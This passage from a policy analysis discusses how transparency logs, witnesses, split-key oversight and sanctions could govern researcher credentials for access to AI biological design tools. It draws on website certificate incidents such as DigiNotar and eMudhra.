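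Providers would have to refuse any credential whose second commitment was wrong, because otherwise a corrupt employee could fill that field with random bytes. The university could publish H(z), and the vetting body could attach a zero-knowledge proof that the same hidden number produces both H(z) and C(n, z). The provider could check the proof without learning z, so it couldn't search for the university's other entries. If z leaked, strangers could count the university's credentials but couldn't read the names. Changing z every year would limit how many credentials they could count.

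## Who should run the log, read it and act on it?

Blinding stops strangers from reading the log entries, but someone must still be able to open them and do so often enough to catch fraud. The cryptographic designs include little detail about who that would be. The evidence on institutions comes from website certificates, the few organisations that already witness logs, and proposals for controlling biological tools. Nobody has tried different sets of readers on a researcher log, so the comparison between them rests on reasoning.

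### Three sets of readers

A fully public log shows everyone the plain entries. A blinded public log lets everyone copy the entries, but only an overseer can open all of them. Fasllija describes an option in which each entry includes an encrypted copy of the credential that only trusted auditors can decrypt. Scientists and universities could still use the secrets they hold to find their own entries. A private log is open only to providers and overseers.

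| | Fully public | Public but blinded | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could notice an impostor | The scientist, her university and her colleagues | The scientist and her university, if they have the right secrets, and the overseer | The overseer, if it contacts her |
| Who could notice an invented postdoc | The university | The university, if entries commit to its secret, and the overseer | The overseer, if it asks the university |
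| Who could notice an odd scope or a new institution | Any reader | The overseer | The overseer and providers |
| Whom scientists must trust | Every stranger who reads the log | Whoever can open entries | Every reader's staff and security |
| What a leak would cost | Nothing more, since the entries are already public | The contents of every entry the stolen key opens | Every entry in the stolen copy |

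Companies may prefer the private log, but it excludes the people best able to spot a fake researcher. An AI company can't tell from an entry that a postdoc supposedly working on influenza at a real university doesn't exist.

The operator of a private log could send each university its own entries, but might leave one out. *Transparency Logs*, transparency.dev's guide to checking logs, points out that an ordinary log can't prove that a search returned every match. To check that nothing is missing, a university that never sees the whole log would need a tree arranged by institution, like the one A-SIT proposes for European wallets.

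A private log also becomes less private with every reader. Suppose 30 providers each keep a full copy, and each has a 1% chance a year of a break-in that exposes it. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

or 26%, and over ten years it is 95%. A blinded log's secrets are in fewer places, but a stolen key also opens the old entries, which strangers have already copied.

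Some of a private log's readers would also be commercial rivals, so it wouldn't reliably keep a company's unannounced projects from its competitors.

For dangerous scopes, the blinded public log seems the best of the three, because universities can still check it and thieves don't get a list of targets. It also gives the overseer the most power.

### Witnesses for a private log

If providers insist on a private log, its operator can still publish the tree heads, which contain no names or scopes, and have witnesses countersign them.

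Suppose a corrupt employee issues a rogue credential in June, and it is logged as entry 3,112. In September journalists start asking questions, and the operator wants to remove the entry. An overseer who arrives the following year can download all the entries, compute the root for the June tree and compare it with the one that the witnesses signed in June. If the operator has removed or altered entry 3,112, the two roots will differ. This check doesn't require the overseer to have been watching in June or the witnesses to read any entries.

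Witnesses do receive some hashes in the consistency proofs, sometimes of single entries, so every entry needs some secret random bytes to prevent guessing.

The signatures on the tree head show that the record is intact, but not whether anyone has read the entries. transparency.dev compares an unread log to security cameras in a shop where nobody watches the screens. The recordings help explain a theft only after the thief has left.

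A recent failure on the web shows how long a public record can go unchecked. In April 2025 eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, created signing keys so weak that anyone could find them by trying the numbers below 256. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, the certificates containing the matching public keys were public for about 18 months and passed two audit cycles before an outsider reported the flaw in October 2026. But he could examine the certificates without asking permission, which he would have needed if the log were private.

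A researcher scheme could require each official reader to sign a monthly statement that it had matched all entries up to a certain number with the case files. If a rogue entry was found later, investigators would know who had claimed to check it, though the signature wouldn't prove that anyone had done the work. Drills with false credentials would test the readers more directly.

### Operators, witnesses and monitors

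The vetting body has the staff and data to run the log itself, and this would be the cheapest arrangement. However, the security analysis in *Certificate Transparency with Enhancements and Short Proofs* (2017) allows either the log's maintainer or the certificate authority to be dishonest, but assumes that they do not collude. If one organisation does both jobs, one corrupt manager or intruder may control both. Independent witnesses would still prevent split views, but the vetting body could delay an embarrassing revocation or close the log to readers when it suited them, on the pretext of maintenance.

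An AI company that ran the log would have a different conflict of interest. It could hold back entries for scientists waiting to use a competitor's model. If it could also read the entries, it would have a list of potential customers.

A neutral operator doesn't need expertise in biology. *Credential Issuance Transparency* treats the operator as an untrusted party that receives only public information, though it notes that possibly none of the existing parties will want the job. Small organisations already do similar work. IPng, for example, runs production logs for website certificates. A university computing network might be another candidate. The second log should have a different operator, so that one bankruptcy or dispute doesn't stop the scheme.

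Witnesses have even less to do, and some of the infrastructure exists. Google's TrustFabric team operates the ArmoredWitness network, which transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* describes as able to serve many logs, whatever their entries contain. But one organisation is responsible for all of its witnesses, and the article calls for more independent ones. According to transparency.dev, Google's other witnesses were still staging versions, and production ones were being prepared. Geomys, a software company, runs another test service, and its *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the service may have bugs and that its alarms don't page anyone. A researcher log would need firmer promises than these, since no new credential could work without the witnesses' signatures.

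Google also provides biological tools. Carter and Butchello describe how its DeepMind laboratory gives academic users fuller access than other users to AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. This wouldn't disqualify Google as a witness, because a witness sees no names and can do little harm alone beyond refusing to sign. But Google should have only one vote, however many machines it runs.

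Fasllija's *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems* describes a common rule for choosing the number of witnesses. To tolerate f dishonest witnesses, a system uses 3f + 1 witnesses and requires 2f + 1 signatures, so tolerating one takes four witnesses and three signatures. Hicks warns that a system with too few witnesses may stall. If any two of the four are offline, the log stops and the vetting body can't record a revocation. Seven witnesses and five signatures would tolerate two failures, but somebody would have to persuade seven organisations to take part.

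In Parakeet, the key-transparency design behind this example, witnesses can also pressure the operator. If the operator ignores a user's request to change a key, the user can take the request to the witnesses, who then refuse to sign any later update until the operator includes it. A scientist whose stolen phone still held a working credential could use the same procedure to force a revocation into the log. This would be a harsh measure, because every other scientist's new credential would have to wait too.

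Feldman and colleagues point out that sponsor institutions already vet their staff, so they are the natural monitors for their own entries. A hired monitor could cover institutions too small to do this themselves, but the vetting body shouldn't choose or pay that monitor, because it would benefit from one that charges little and doesn't look closely. Providers could fund the work through a levy, and the overseer could award the contract.

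### Who has the authority to oversee it?

Berke and colleagues, whose RAND proposal would log biological designs, found three obstacles more serious than the technical ones. Nobody has the governance structures to operate shared infrastructure, an audit requirement would burden some researchers much more than others, and institutions have limited capacity to review the records and act on them. The team recommends that policymakers commission a governance design process before investing further in the technology.

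These findings are expert judgement and apply to credentials only by analogy. A design log would follow every sequence through every tool, while a credential log might gain 14 entries a day, so reading it would take far less work. The work would also be divided differently, with scientists applying once a year and the sponsor institutions doing most of the checking. The lack of a governing institution seems to be the finding that applies best, because a credential log would need one set of rules for AI companies, DNA suppliers and universities, none of which has authority over the others.

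Several official bodies have some of the necessary skills or powers, but none appears to have a mandate to inspect the files of an organization that vets researchers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that CAISI lead the testing of biological design tools, with help from a government taskforce on AI and national security. CAISI could help decide which tools need a credential, but testing software would not prepare it well to find out whether a laboratory is a front. CSIS also asks lawmakers to match CAISI's funding to its responsibilities, which would matter even more if CAISI had to investigate institutions.

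The Federal Select Agent Program is a closer fit for the task, because it inspects the laboratories it registers, and the FBI screens people who need access to the listed agents. But its authority over a laboratory depends on whether the laboratory possesses those agents, not on whether it uses AI tools.

A new federal body is another possibility. EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, has called for federal infrastructure to manage access to sensitive biological data. The proposal is about data, but such a system would also need to vet its users and might share an overseer with a credential scheme. A hackathon paper, *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), compared 18 American and British policy instruments with the needs of protein engineering and found the governance fragmented and mostly concerned with later stages, such as DNA synthesis. The paper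 was written in a weekend, so its count is only a rough guide.

European law already requires independent audits of "qualified" trust services, such as companies that issue legally binding electronic signatures. Those auditors could check how a vetting body protects its keys and keeps its records, but they would need other expertise to judge a virologist's project. A clean audit can also be misleading. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that until shortly before the paper's publication, DigiNotar's website displayed an audit report attesting that the company complied with a European standard for issuing certificates.

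Until a legislature acts, providers could create an overseer by contract. They would agree to accept credentials only from a vetting body that admits a named auditor, hands over any file within a fixed time and can't dismiss the auditor on its own. This would be weaker than a statute because the auditor could not compel a university to answer, and the providers could end the arrangement when it became expensive.

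### Limits on the overseer

An overseer who can open every entry has a list of the people and laboratories with access to dangerous capabilities. A corrupt official could sell that list, or an intruder could steal it. Key splitting reduces this risk by dividing the key that opens entries among several people, none of whom can use it alone.

In the simplest version, the key is a number, s, hidden in the equation of a straight line:

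f(x) = s + ax

where a is random. Take s = 42 and a = 17. Three officials each receive one point on the line: f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find f(0), which is 42. One official alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can start from any value of s. Real systems use the same idea with enormous numbers and arithmetic modulo a prime.

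Adding a term in x² turns the line into a curve that three points determine. Any three of five officials could then open an entry, so a thief would have to corrupt or rob three of them. But if three officials lost their shares, nobody could open the old entries. The officials should work for different organisations, perhaps including a data protection authority and an association of universities, since five people in one office may all obey the same director.

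If the officials combine their key shares on one computer, that computer then holds the whole key. It is safer for each official's device to do part of the decryption and pass on only the result, so that the complete key is never in one place.

Requiring three approvals per entry works for investigating one suspect, but not for comparing all 5,000 credentials with their case files. Officials who had to approve 5,000 requests would soon stop reading them. They could instead approve the whole comparison as a single job. Software on an isolated machine would then run it and report only the mismatches.

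The scheme should also log each opening, with the entry, the official who asked, the time and the reason. *Credential Issuance Transparency* mentions such logs, which can expose hidden breaches of a data-protection policy and let the public check how often officials look at data. To enforce this, each official's device could decrypt an entry only after receiving an inclusion proof for the request, just as a provider accepts only logged credentials. The scientist could learn of the opening after, say, 90 days, unless a court extended the secrecy to protect an investigation.

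The access log can't record what happens after decryption. An official who keeps a copy of a decrypted file can read it again, or pass it on, without making another request.

### A vetting body that nobody can drop

Browser makers have also dropped certificate authorities other than DigiNotar and Symantec. Mozilla acted against StartCom and WoSign in October 2016, and Chrome did so in March 2017, according to Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates*. Finding another authority was a nuisance for customers, but they had many to choose from. After its own failure, the certificate authority eMudhra decided to leave the website certificate business and offered its customers replacements from a competitor, Sectigo, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*.

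The sanction is harder to use when customers can't find a replacement in time. Much of the Dutch government relied on DigiNotar, and the break-in nearly shut down most government websites, according to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011). Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, announced that Microsoft would block all of DigiNotar's certificates worldwide but, at the Dutch government's explicit request, would delay this protection by a week in the Netherlands, the country with the most DigiNotar certificates.

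A single vetting body would put every provider in the Dutch government's position. If providers dropped it, all 5,000 scientists would lose access at once, including those working on an outbreak. Vetting them again at three hours each would take 15,000 hours, or about five months for 20 reviewers. The vetting body's managers would know this, so they would have little reason to fear being dropped.

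A second vetting body would make the threat credible, but every provider would have to trust two issuers, and an impostor could apply to the more careless one. A reserve body that normally issues nothing might be a reasonable compromise. It would keep a signing key, a few trained reviewers and an up-to-date copy of the case files, though that copy would create another place from which the files could be stolen.

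A failed issuer can continue its other work while another body signs for it, as has happened on the web. Chrome and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from the authority Entrust in late 2024. Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers* explains that Entrust kept serving its customers through a partnership with another authority, SSL.com, and the certificates now chain to SSL.com's roots. The reserve body could sign in the same way for a vetting body with sound reviewers but poor key management. This would not help if the reviewers were corrupt, because the reserve body would be signing their decisions.

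### Remedies short of distrust

Stopping new issuance is the quickest remedy and the easiest to reverse. In May 2026 Let's Encrypt discovered that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a field that browser makers' rules required. Its *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) reports that it stopped issuing certificates, changed its configuration and started again. Revocation for the affected group continued to work. A vetting body should likewise keep its status list running while it stops approving people. A two-week halt would delay about 190 new credentials, but scientists who already had one could carry on working. The halt would not affect rogue credentials already in use.

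The log can help limit how many credentials need re-vetting. If investigators learn that an intruder had the signing key for three months, they can concentrate on the roughly 1,250 credentials logged in that period. If each takes three hours to re-vet, 20 reviewers would need about five weeks. Meanwhile, providers could suspend only the most dangerous scopes on those credentials.

On the web, investigators used the logs in a similar way after the eMudhra report. Singh's *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised* cites a report that no website certificates from the six affected website issuers had appeared in the logs before Chrome blocked them. This made a large hidden fraud less likely but didn't rule it out, because some software accepts unlogged certificates.

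Providers can also reject only the credentials issued after a certain date. Chrome announced this sanction in 2025 for two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, after a year of compliance failures. Google's *Upcoming Changes to the Chrome Root Store* explains that Chrome checks the date of the earliest logging receipt in each certificate. The log supplies this date, so the authority can't backdate it. If the date is after July 31, 2025, Chrome rejects the certificate by default, while older certificates work until they expire.

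A researcher scheme could do this without relying on dates. Providers would choose the last tree head they trusted and accept only credentials with an inclusion proof against that tree, to which the vetting body couldn't add new credentials. If credentials last a year and renewals are spread evenly, half the scientists would still have access after six months and none after twelve. Providers would have time to set up a replacement, and the vetting body would know when its role would end. This cut-off is a poor response to fraud that began long ago, because it leaves the oldest rogue credentials valid.

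Sometimes the vetting body will have to revoke many credentials at once, even though they look sound. CESNET, the Czech academic network, faced this in July 2026 when its certificate supplier, HARICA, twice broke its own issuing policy. Industry rules required HARICA to revoke the affected certificates within five days, and some administrators who had replaced theirs after the first mistake had to do it again, according to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026). Software can replace website certificates automatically, but reviewers would have to interview researchers again. A five-day rule for researchers would therefore need exceptions for low-risk scopes, or enough spare reviewers to meet it.

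Mozilla (2025) gave certificate authorities until December 1, 2025, to plan for mass revocations. A vetting body should have such a plan before it issues its first credential. The plan should cover who can order each remedy and who takes over the body's files and status list if it closes.

Providers should agree on the remedies in advance too. After the eMudhra report, Firefox had a block in place in under three hours, while Apple took until October 19 and Microsoft until October 20. Google and Mozilla let eMudhra's existing older certificates expire, while Microsoft planned to remove all of eMudhra's remaining roots from November 16. Differences like these would leave a scientist accepted by an AI company but refused by a DNA supplier, and would let an impostor keep using whichever provider acted last.
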